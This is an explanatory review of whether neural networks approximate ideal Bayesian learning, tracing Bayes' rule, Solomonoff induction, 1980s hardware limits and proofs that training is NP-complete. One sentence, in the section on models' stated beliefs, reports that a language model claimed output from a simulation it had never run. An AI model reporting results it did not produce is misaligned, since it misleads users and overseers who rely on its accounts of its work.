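# Do neural networks approximate ideal Bayesian learning? The question and the dispute over computing cost, from the 1980s to 2026

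## What an ideal Bayesian learner is, and three ways a network could resemble one

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data in which the learner gives every hypothesis under consideration a probability and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as data come in. A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, and training gradually adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. This process involves no list of hypotheses and no probabilities for them. Since the late 1980s, researchers have still asked whether trained networks behave roughly as a Bayesian learner would.

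Exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation for almost any problem of practical size, so a procedure that came close to it with much less would be valuable. Neural networks also demanded a lot of computation, and in the 1980s and 1990s many researchers dismissed them partly because the computers of the day ran them too slowly. Cheaper computing later reversed that judgement.

### Bayes' rule and a drawer of coins

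For a hypothesis $H$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule is

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the learner sees the data. The likelihood, $P(D \mid H)$, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, $P(H \mid D)$, is the probability of the hypothesis after the learner sees the data. The denominator adds up prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, so that the posteriors sum to one.

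Orloff and Bloom (2014) work through an example with three types of coin in *Bayesian Updating*. Type A lands heads with probability 0.5, type B with 0.6 and type C with 0.9. A drawer holds two coins of type A and one each of B and C, so the priors for a coin drawn at random are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first toss comes up heads. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood of heads gives 0.25, 0.15 and 0.225, and dividing these by their sum, 0.625, gives posteriors of 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36.

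To forecast the next toss, the Bayesian learner averages the three coins' chances of heads, weighted by their posteriors, instead of choosing one coin: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.668. This average is called the posterior predictive. The last two rows below repeat the calculation after a second head and then a tail.

| Tosses so far | Type A (0.5) | Type B (0.6) | Type C (0.9) | Forecast of heads |
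|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| heads | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.360 | 0.668 |
| heads, heads | 0.299 | 0.216 | 0.485 | 0.716 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.526 | 0.303 | 0.171 | 0.599 |

After two heads, type C is the most probable type, and a learner that used only type C would give heads a probability of 0.9. The average gives heads a much lower probability, so it better predicts the tail that follows.

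A tester can check two features of this arithmetic without knowing the learner's prior. The first is that the order of the tosses makes no difference, so two heads and a tail lead to the bottom row in any sequence. The second is the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian's expected future belief to equal the present belief. Before the first toss the forecast is 0.625. A head would raise it to 0.668 and a tail would lower it to 0.553, and the average of those two figures, weighted by their chances (0.625 and 0.375), is again 0.625. A learner that could predict which way its own forecast would move on average would violate this property.

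The prior matters too, at least when there are few data. In another class text, Orloff and Bloom's *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (2014), the drawer holds two coins of type A, two of B and one of C, and the probability of type C after the same two heads is 0.399 instead of 0.485. Each answer is correct given its prior. The physicist David MacKay wrote in a textbook chapter that "there is no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions". A Bayesian learner is ideal relative to its prior, so a bad prior can make it predict poorly.

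### The marginal likelihood and the price of flexibility

Often the learner has to compare whole models, each of them a family of hypotheses with adjustable parameters. The quantity that does this is the marginal likelihood, or evidence: the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over its prior. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, write it as

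$$P(D \mid M) = \int P(D \mid w, M)\,P(w \mid M)\,dw$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters of model $M$. In words, it is the chance of getting exactly these data if one draws the parameters at random from the prior and then lets the model generate.

Bayesian model comparison favors a flexible model over a simpler one only when the simpler one predicts the data poorly. Suppose a coin is tossed ten times, and one model says it is fair while the other says its bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The second model includes the fair coin as a special case, so with the right choice of bias it can always fit at least as well. But it has to spread its probability evenly over the eleven possible counts of heads, giving each 0.091. The fair-coin model gives five heads a probability of 0.246, so that result favors it by a factor of 2.7. It gives nine heads a probability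 of only 0.0098, so that result favors the second model. Starting from even odds, Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics 331-Week 2* puts the probability of a biased coin after nine heads at 0.90.

The penalty grows quickly with the number of parameters. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, compares two explanations of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11: adding a fixed whole number each time, and a cubic formula with three fractional coefficients. Both fit perfectly. The first model has two free numbers, each between −50 and 50, so it gives the sequence a probability of about one in ten thousand. The cubic model also needs the right numerator and denominator for each of three fractions, so it gives the sequence a probability of only 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds are forty million to one in favour of the simpler rule, although MacKay gave the two models equal priors and built in no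 preference for simplicity. The exact odds depend on the ranges he chose, as he concedes, but the simpler rule is favoured whatever the ranges.

The penalty depends on how thinly a model's prior spreads over possible data, and the number of parameters is only a loose guide to that, so a large model does not always lose. Lotfi and colleagues add a second warning, which matters for networks. A model with a higher marginal likelihood may not perform better on new data. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each data point in turn, predicting the first from the prior alone, the second given the first, and so on. A model with a vague prior predicts the first few points very badly, and those low probabilities stay in the product even if the model then learns fast and predicts new data better than its rival.

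### Solomonoff induction

Everything so far assumes that somebody has written down the hypotheses. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed to remove that choice by including every computer program. The data are a string of bits $x$, and *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), one of several recent works to liken networks to this ideal, defines the probability of $x$ as

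$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over every program $p$ that makes a universal computer $U$ print an output beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. Since $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance of producing $p$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit, $M(x)$ is the chance that $U$, fed random bits, prints an output beginning with $x$. A program ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times the weight. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, which is Bayesian prediction with higher priors for shorter programs.

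The learner is ideal in the sense that its total loss can exceed that of any predictor it includes by only a fixed amount. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof for any Bayesian mixture of predictors. The mixture's probability for any sequence is a sum of positive terms, one for each predictor. If a predictor has a weight of $w$, its term is $w$ times the probability it gives the sequence, so the mixture's probability is at least that large. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened. By this measure, the mixture's total loss can exceed the predictor's by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, however long the sequence runs. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, the limit is 100 bits, or an average of 0.0001 bits per forecast over a million forecasts. If a computable process generates the data, the mixture's forecasts also converge, with probability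 one, on the true probabilities.

Because of such results, Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considered the problem of sequence prediction solved in principle, but nobody can run the solution. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for why. Given any forecasting program, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and choosing as the next bit one to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. A computer can carry out this recipe, so the sequence is computable, yet the program's forecasts never converge on it. Therefore no program can make forecasts that converge on every computable sequence.

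One can still approximate $M(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer. But a forecast is a ratio of two such quantities, so an extra hour of computing may move the estimate further from the true value. Forecasts also depend on the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The usual replies to these problems are that different machines' forecasts converge given enough data, and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations do not always converge. Solomonoff induction is best taken as a definition of a limit, and it gives little help in deciding which feasible method comes nearest.

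### Networks, training and the FLOP

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Each setting of the weights makes the network compute a particular function from inputs to outputs, so a Bayesian treats each setting as a hypothesis.

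Training needs a loss function, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the examples. For networks that output probabilities this is usually the log loss again. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then starts from random weights and repeats a small step many times. It takes a random batch of examples, works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

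$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w)$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. The procedure ends with a single setting of the weights, whereas a Bayesian learner would keep a probability for every setting. Because the starting point and the batches are random, a second run ends at a different setting.

Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point arithmetic operations. A network that uses each weight once per example performs about two FLOPs per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the direction of the step takes about four more, for a total of about six FLOPs per weight per example. One pass over a million examples with a million weights therefore takes about six trillion FLOPs.

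The Bayesian calculation over the same weights takes far more computation. Even a hundred weights with ten permitted values each give 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses to score. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the denominator of Bayes' rule, which requires an integral over all possible weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability, avoids the integral but scales poorly as networks grow. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) still described averaging predictions over a full posterior on the weights as computationally prohibitive for large language models, the networks that generate text in chatbots.

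### Three claims that sound alike

"Neural networks are approximately Bayesian" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. As Sterkenburg notes, one can reconstruct almost any conclusion after the fact as the result of applying Bayes' rule to some suitable prior. In all three senses, therefore, the claim is meaningful only if researchers specify the prior before the test, or test for a property that Bayesian learners have whatever their prior, such as the martingale property.

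**Training samples weights roughly from the posterior.** The claim is that SGD, run thousands of times from different starting points, arrives at each function about as often as that function's posterior probability implies. If the posterior gives one function 90% and another 10%, about 900 runs in 1,000 should end at the first. One natural prior, which Mingard and colleagues use in work that Sterkenburg discusses, gives each function a probability equal to the share of random weight settings that produce it. Ruling out the functions that contradict the training data and rescaling the remaining shares gives the posterior.

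This resemblance would be less plausible if SGD kept finding functions that are rare under the posterior. It would also be less plausible if changing the batch size or learning rate greatly changed how often SGD finds each function, since neither setting appears in Bayes' rule. How large a change is too large is a judgement call. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes one such comparison, in which the posterior matched the trained networks to first order, with second-order differences that could come from the training settings. Even if the match were perfect, one trained network would be a single draw from the posterior, so getting the posterior predictive would require training many networks and averaging their predictions.

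**A trained network carries out Bayesian updating on its input.** Here the weights are fixed, and the evidence is the network's input. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its input. If a network is trained on sequences of tosses, with a fresh coin from the drawer for each sequence, then after one head the output that minimises its expected log loss is 0.668, the posterior predictive. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove the general version. Given any context, expected log loss is lowest when the output equals the true conditional probability of the answer, and if the tasks are drawn at random from some distribution, that probability is the posterior predictive with the task distribution as prior. They state that they do not claim a posterior over weights.

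The theorem describes the predictor with the lowest possible loss, but it doesn't establish whether a real network reaches that minimum. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues built tasks with a known posterior. In one, each sequence gradually reveals a secret one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols, and the correct forecast for a new symbol is an even spread over the partners not yet taken. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings and training used 100,000, so memorizing those pairings would not help. Small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, matched the uncertainty of the exact posterior to within about a thousandth of a bit. Plain layered networks of similar size had errors orders of magnitude larger. Their mismatch with the known posterior predictive refutes the claim that they approximate ideal Bayesian learning, but only for that architecture on that task. This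 is why the claim is hard to settle for networks in general. A forecast that changed with the order of the coin tosses would also count against it.

**A model's stated or implied beliefs obey Bayes' rule.** This applies to language models that give probabilities when asked, or whose choices imply them. The most basic test is whether these numbers follow the rules of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, test this with Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, bets on both at those prices cost 1.1 and return exactly 1. When the researchers asked models related questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of error. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario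 in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4.

A harder test gives the model a prior, the likelihoods and some data, and compares its stated posterior with the exact one. A persistent gap counts against the claim. Filbry and colleagues found large gaps in every model that had to answer without first reasoning in writing. With written reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer on problems with a closed-form solution. On problems without one, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but reported output from one it had never run. Given a Python interpreter, it wrote a correct simulation and matched the Bayesian benchmark. This counts as success on the third claim, but it came from step-by-step calculation and would look the same whether or not SGD samples from a posterior.

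## 1985 to 1989: Neural networks on computers too slow for them

In the mid-1980s researchers had two main ways to train a network with hidden units, the units between the inputs and the outputs. The Boltzmann machine drew random samples from a probability distribution, as many Bayesian methods do, and was extremely slow. Backpropagation did no sampling and took far less computation, but training a network of useful size with it could still take days or weeks on a computer of the time.

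### Random settling and backpropagation

Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, used units with two states, on and off. The units update one at a time. Each adds up its weighted inputs into a total $z$ and switches on with probability $1/(1+e^{-z/T})$. $T$ works like a temperature. When it is high, the units switch almost at random, and when it is low, they nearly always turn on if $z$ is positive and off if it is negative. After enough updates the network reaches an equilibrium in which it visits each combination of on and off units with a fixed probability. This is MCMC, except that the random walk is over the states of the units while the weights stay fixed.

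The randomness has a purpose. According to *Boltzmann Machines*, an occasional step in the wrong direction lets the network jump over barriers that would otherwise trap it. Starting at a high temperature and cooling gradually, a technique known as simulated annealing, brings it to equilibrium sooner. But learning requires the network to settle again and again, because the change to the weight between units $i$ and $j$ is

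$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle s_i s_j\rangle_{\text{free}}$$

The first term is how often both units are on while the training examples hold the visible units in place, and the second is how often both are on when the network runs freely. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give the settling schedule for a tiny example in the 1985 paper, a network that passes four patterns through two hidden units. Each settling took ten units of time, where one unit of time gives each network unit about one chance to update. Even if the network settles only once per pattern and four more times while running freely, one change of the weights takes 80 units of time, plus the time to collect the statistics.

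Both terms are also estimates from a limited number of samples, so their difference is noisy. Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2010) explain that the learning rate therefore had to be very small even in small networks, so training required a great many weight changes. For large networks with several layers, they judged the original procedure "much too slow to be practical". In *Deterministic Boltzmann Learning Performs Steepest Descent in Weight-Space* (1989), Hinton showed that a version without randomness learns much faster and still minimises the same function, except at rare discontinuities.

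Backpropagation avoids settling altogether. The network computes its outputs in one forward pass, and a backward pass then works out how the loss depends on each weight:

$$\delta_i = f'(z_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,\delta_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = a_i\,\delta_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$, $f'$ is the slope of its fixed function, and $\delta_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the summed input of unit $j$. The output units' $\delta$ values come directly from the errors, and those for each earlier layer come from the values in the layer after it.

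The saving is easiest to see in NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. Researchers of the period used it as a speed benchmark. It had 13,826 weights, so nudging each one in turn to measure its effect on the loss would take 13,826 forward passes per example. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, counted the operations that backpropagation needs instead. It usually needs six FLOPs per weight, but only four for weights leading from the inputs, because there is no earlier layer to pass the errors to. The average for NETtalk is 4.23 FLOPs per weight, so the whole calculation takes little more computation than two forward passes.

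### What "too slow" meant in numbers

The fullest account of the hardware is MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, commissioned it to help decide whether to support neural networks. The study's panels worked between October 1987 and February 1988 and heard some 250 presentations. They measured speed in interconnects per second, the number of weights a machine can multiply and sum each second. The last column below compares each machine with the study's estimate for a fly, 10⁹ interconnects per second.

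| Machine | Price | Interconnects per second | Time to do one second of a fly's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT | $5,000 | 25,000 | 11 hours |
| Sun 3 workstation | $20,000 | 250,000 | 67 minutes |
| Warp, ten processors | $300,000 | 10 million | 100 seconds |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | $2 million | 13 million | 77 seconds |
| Texas Instruments Odyssey board | $15,000 | 20 million | 50 seconds |
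| Cray X-MP supercomputer | $4 million | 50 million | 20 seconds |

These figures are rough. Another table in the same report puts the Odyssey at 5 million and the PC at 160,000, and the panel that compiled the figures advised trusting only differences of at least a factor of ten. The Odyssey could store only about 256,000 weights, compared with the Cray's two million, so it was less of a bargain than these figures suggest.

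The estimate for a human was 10¹⁶ interconnects per second, based on about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, operating 100 times a second. The Cray would have needed more than six years to do one second of that work. Such comparisons measure only the number of operations, so they don't show whether a network running at a fly's speed could do anything a fly does.

Training times give a better idea of what researchers could attempt. NETtalk could learn its 12,022 examples in ten passes, according to Witbrock and Zagha, who also list the measured training speeds of a dozen machines. A VAX 780 minicomputer handled 27,000 connections per second, so ten passes would take it about 17 hours, which was slow but bearable. Speech took much more computing. At Carnegie Mellon University, Witbrock had been training networks to recognise spoken digits, a first step towards transcribing continuous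 speech. Training took around 10,000 passes through very large amounts of data, and a typical run lasted a week on a Convex C-1, which was more than sixty times as fast as the VAX. At its benchmark speed, the Convex would have done roughly five trillion FLOPs in that week, a little less than a million-weight network needs for a single pass over a million examples.

In the study, MIT Lincoln Laboratory concluded that the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness" unless researchers got better hardware. The report called 1960 to 1980 the "wilderness years", when money went elsewhere after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critique of single-layer networks.

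### Evidence that hardware was only part of the problem

The same report contains considerable evidence that slow computers were not the only obstacle. The panels heard about 77 applications and examined 11 closely. Only four of these were in use, all on personal computers. The simulation panel calculated the computing needs of the applications for which it had figures. The most demanding, a system for tracking several targets at once, needed 300,000 interconnects per second, which a single Sun workstation could nearly manage. Balancing a broom needed about 1,000.

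Low demand could be a result of slow machines, since researchers tend to choose problems their computers can handle. Three of the larger systems updated at most once a second because the simulators could go no faster, and the panel expected a version for use in the field to need at least ten times the speed. The panel suggested that existing work was modest in size either because researchers lacked powerful simulators or because they did not understand how to scale networks up, but it did not choose between these explanations.

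Lack of money may also have held the field back. MIT Lincoln Laboratory said that a general lack of support had limited applications, and that researchers used cheap personal computers because nobody funded the work. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that the laboratory's study had suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years. Companies were interested by then, and Popular Science's *From the archives* counted more than 100 working on neural networks.

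The study also surveyed experts and received 40 responses. Asked for the critical factor limiting applications, 42% chose mathematical theory and 27% chose the design of complex networks. Hardware was not among the named options, so the survey is weak evidence about computing, but it suggests that many specialists thought they lacked ideas as well as computing speed.

Some of the people who made the case for better hardware also had a stake in it. The chairman of the simulation panel came from Texas Instruments, which made the Odyssey, and other members came from companies that sold neural network simulators. The report described systems like the MX-1, an experimental machine that Lincoln Laboratory was itself developing, as the most useful kind. These interests are a reason to treat the warning about the wilderness partly as a funding request, though they don't make the speed figures wrong.

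The argument for faster computers was strongest for tasks that nobody had yet attempted at full scale. The simulation panel estimated that recognising 10,000 separate spoken words in real time would take 300 million interconnects per second, six times the Cray's speed. A vision system would take between 5 billion and 3 trillion. The panel's estimates for training were less reliable. For one common type of network, it assumed that the number of passes through the training examples must equal the number of examples. By that rule NETtalk would have needed 12,022 passes, about 1,200 times as many as it actually needed. Existing computers could already handle smaller tasks. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used a single workstation to train a network to read handwritten digits.

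### Warp, the Connection Machine and the GF11

Several groups tried to gain speed by running one network on many processors. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, used Warp, a Carnegie Mellon machine with ten processors in a row. Their first program gave each processor a tenth of the network, which limited the network's size and made the processors wait for their own memory. In the second program, nine processors each ran the entire network on different examples, and the tenth added up the weight changes. This program trained NETtalk at 17 million connections per second, 340 times as fast as the minicomputer that had first run it. Each connection here includes both the forward and the backward pass, so it represents about twice the work of an interconnect in the DARPA study.

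The Carnegie Mellon group also used Warp to train a network of 105,084 connections to find the road for a self-driving van. The training made 40 passes through about 50,000 simulated images and took about five hours, including the time to generate the images. At the original NETtalk minicomputer's speed of 50,000 connections per second, the training alone would have taken seven weeks.

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 simple processors, with neural networks in mind. The first backpropagation program for it gave every weight its own processor. NETtalk had fewer than 14,000 weights, so it could use only about a quarter of the machine, and it ran at 2.6 million connections per second. The processors spent much of their time passing numbers to one another. A later model, the CM-2, reached 40 million. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that a different program on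 the CM-2 ran at 400 to 650 million, so better programming alone may have increased the speed tenfold. In *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis said that the machine had still been "thousands of times too slow" to make neural networks really work.

IBM's experimental GF11 was much faster than either. Witbrock and Zagha gave each processor a copy of the network and its own share of the examples. They measured 901 million connections per second on NETtalk with 356 of the machine's 566 processors working. That is 3.8 billion FLOPs per second, or 1.9 billion interconnects per second, nearly twice the study's figure for a fly. At the benchmark speeds, the speech runs that took a week on the Convex would have taken about 20 minutes on the GF11.

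The headline figure somewhat overstates the GF11's performance. It leaves out the time needed to load the data, because the disks were not yet operating. More importantly, the program changed the weights only once per pass, after adding up the changes from all 12,022 examples. NETtalk's ten-pass result came from changing the weights after every example, or about 120,000 times instead of ten. A machine that runs through the examples faster may therefore still take longer to learn, as Witbrock and Zagha noted. They estimated that with 512 processors and a weight change after every 512 examples, the speed would fall to about 180 million connections per second. They hoped the problem would matter less for speech, since pooled changes had worked better in some of Witbrock's experiments.

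### The forecast for the mid-1990s

MIT Lincoln Laboratory forecast that within five or six years, proposed technologies would make possible networks of about 10¹⁰ interconnects running at 10¹² interconnects per second, 20,000 times the speed of the Cray X-MP. These technologies were gallium arsenide chips, analog chips that store weights as electrical resistances, and optical devices. The laboratory foresaw no major hardware bottleneck in that time if DARPA pursued a balanced programme of development. The simulation panel was far more cautious in its part of the report, expecting only another tenfold improvement from ordinary digital processors and memory by the end of the century.

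Specialised neural hardware fell well short of the main forecast. The CNAPS, from the Oregon company Adaptive Solutions, was one of the fastest neural computers on sale in the mid-1990s. It had up to 512 processors, each of which could perform 25 million multiply-and-add steps a second, for a peak of about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ interconnects per second. That was roughly an eightieth of the forecast speed. The processors' own memory held about two million eight-bit weights, one five-thousandth of the forecast size. The SYNAPSE-1 from Siemens peaked at about 5 × 10⁹ interconnects per second. Both machines used conventional digital silicon.

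The cautious forecast was too pessimistic. In December 1996 Intel's ASCI Red, a supercomputer built from thousands of ordinary PC processors for Sandia National Laboratories, passed 10¹² FLOPs per second. Each interconnect takes two FLOPs, so this was about 5 × 10¹¹ interconnects per second, half the speed in the main forecast and two or three years late. But ASCI Red cost tens of millions of dollars, and its owners had bought it to simulate nuclear weapons.

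## 1987 to 1993: Arguments and proofs that learning would not scale

In the late 1980s critics argued that the work of training a neural network grew roughly exponentially with the number of inputs, so faster computers would help little. If each additional input quadruples the work, for example, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about five more inputs in the same time. Theorists soon proved results that seemed to support the critics.

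### Toy problems and hill-climbing

The argument began with the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. Earlier theorists had proved that its training procedure would eventually find correct weights whenever such weights existed. In *Perceptrons* (1969, reissued with a new chapter in 1988), Minsky and Papert called this guarantee empty, because a machine that tried every setting in turn would satisfy it too. They thought the important question was how much faster the perceptron learned than such a search. For some geometric tasks, they found that the learning time grew faster than exponentially with the size of the image. They also wrote that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that larger machines and longer runs seldom helped much.

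They had no objection to learning machines as such, but they thought that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". A Bayesian might say that such learning needs an informative prior.

Backpropagation trains networks with hidden units, which the theorems about perceptrons do not cover. In the 1988 chapter, Minsky and Papert replied that backpropagation is still a form of hill-climbing. It makes whatever small change improves the fit, so it can get stuck where every small change makes the fit worse. They also saw no theory showing that success on small problems would carry over to large ones.

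Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, argued that neural networks "scale very badly". His example was XOR, the task of telling whether two binary inputs differ. A network in the connectionists' own handbook had needed 2,232 presentations to learn it, or 558 for each of the four possible inputs. Papert also rejected the idea that weak computers had held networks back. He wrote that the influential new demonstrations all ran on small computers and that researchers could easily have done them in 1970. If so, a lack of computing power explained neither the field's decline nor its revival. His claim about 1970 was fair for XOR, but not for Carnegie Mellon's road-following network of the same year as his paper, which would have taken seven weeks to train on a minicomputer.

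The connectionists' reply was mostly empirical. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had reported in 1986 that backpropagation found a solution in virtually every case they tried. They had no proof that it would continue to do so, and *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990) noted that the claim rested solely on their experience. Their reply on speed was weaker. Hinton's later tutorial slide *What is wrong with back-propagation?* lists as one of the method's faults that "the learning time does not scale well".

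### How training time grew on parity

Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, measured how training time grew with the number of inputs on parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. XOR is parity with two inputs. Parity is about as hard as a task can be for this kind of learner, because knowing seven of eight inputs still leaves a 50% chance of guessing the answer wrong.

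For $n$ inputs, Tesauro and Janssens used $2n$ hidden units and cycled through all $2^n$ patterns, changing the weights after each one. They stopped when every output came within 0.1 of the correct value. For up to five inputs, they ran each combination of settings 10,000 times to find the fastest.

| Inputs ($n$) | Patterns | Average presentations | Presentations per pattern | Presentations divided by $4^n$ |
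|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 95 | 24 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 265 | 33 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,200 | 75 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,100 | 130 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 20,000 | 310 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 100,000 | 800 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 500,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 |

The last column is roughly constant, so they suggested that training time grows as about $4^n$. Each added input doubles the number of patterns and roughly doubles the number of presentations each one needs. The computation per presentation also grows, because larger networks have more weights.

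Seven sizes are few to extrapolate from, and the last two figures come from untuned settings and are accurate only to within about 50%. Tesauro and Janssens also averaged the speeds of the runs, counting a run that never finished as zero, and then inverted the result. This makes the method look better than an ordinary average of times would, because it gives fast runs more influence.

With good settings XOR took 95 presentations, so Papert's 2,232 probably reflected the settings more than the task. Better algorithms also helped. Quickprop, Scott Fahlman's faster variant of backpropagation, learned eight-input parity in about 172 passes instead of 2,000. But each added input still multiplied the number of passes by nearly 1.8, so a few more inputs would cancel the improvement.

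Tesauro and Janssens concluded that backpropagation suited only tasks of low order, where the order is the smallest number of inputs that together give any information about the answer. For parity, the order is the total number of inputs. In NETtalk, the spelling-to-sound network, a single letter gives a good deal of information about its pronunciation. NETtalk had 203 inputs and needed only ten passes through its training data. If its training time had grown like that of parity, no computer could ever have trained it.

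Researchers often could not tell which kind of task they had. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, reproduces a story by Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, from his student days at Berkeley in the early 1980s. He and his fellow students built a network that learned XOR and then gave it a real problem. It ran overnight and for another day without converging. They had no way to tell from this whether it needed a week or a million years, and they went back to other methods. Norvig guessed in 2021 that a modern computer would have finished in five seconds.

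### Judd's loading problem

Training times on parity measure one algorithm on one task, and somebody might invent a better algorithm. Stephen Judd asked whether any algorithm could train every network efficiently. His loading problem is to decide whether any weights make a fixed network give the right output for every example in a given set.

The theory of NP-completeness deals with yes-or-no questions. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can efficiently check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that an efficient algorithm for any one of them would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. A standard example is 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list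 of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, proved that the loading problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no training algorithm is efficient on every combination of network and examples. Honavar (1992), in *Book Review*, lists several restrictions under which the problem remains NP-complete, such as allowing no more than three examples or requiring the network to get only 67% of the examples right. But Judd's proof translates 3SAT into networks that nobody would have built for any other purpose, with irregular connections and more hidden units as the number of inputs grows.

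### Blum and Rivest's three-node network

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, removed that objection. Their network has $n$ binary inputs, two hidden units that each receive all the inputs, and one output unit. Each unit is on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. They proved that deciding whether such a network can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even when the number of examples grows only in proportion to $n$.

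The proof starts from set splitting, a problem already known to be NP-complete. Given a set of items and a list of groups of those items, can one divide the items into two parts so that no group falls entirely in one part? Blum and Rivest turned any such puzzle into training examples, with one input for each item:

- The example with every input off is positive.
- Each example with exactly one input on is negative.
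- For each group, the example with exactly that group's inputs on is positive.

Suppose for now that the output unit is on only when both hidden units are on. Each single-item example must then switch off at least one hidden unit, and that unit determines which part the item goes in. If all of a group's items were in the same part, each item alone would push the same hidden unit's sum below the threshold. Together they would push it lower still, so the network would misclassify the group's positive example. Any weights that fit the examples therefore give a valid split.

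The reverse also holds. For example, with three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, separating item 2 from items 1 and 3 splits both groups. Suppose both hidden units have a threshold of −½. The first has a weight of −1 for item 2 and +3 for items 1 and 3, and the second has a weight of −1 for items 1 and 3 and +3 for item 2. Both hidden units are then on for all three positive examples, and one is off for each negative example. Blum and Rivest also added three inputs and six examples that the network can fit only if the output unit works as assumed.

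### What the theorems left open

These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out efficient training on typical data. The hard training sets in the proofs encode combinatorial puzzles, and a set of handwritten digits is unlikely to contain one. Honavar pointed out that Judd's theorems leave room for efficient training on data in which similar inputs have similar outputs, or which have some spatial or temporal structure. The theorems don't show that such data are easy to learn, either. Only experiments could show how hard typical data were.

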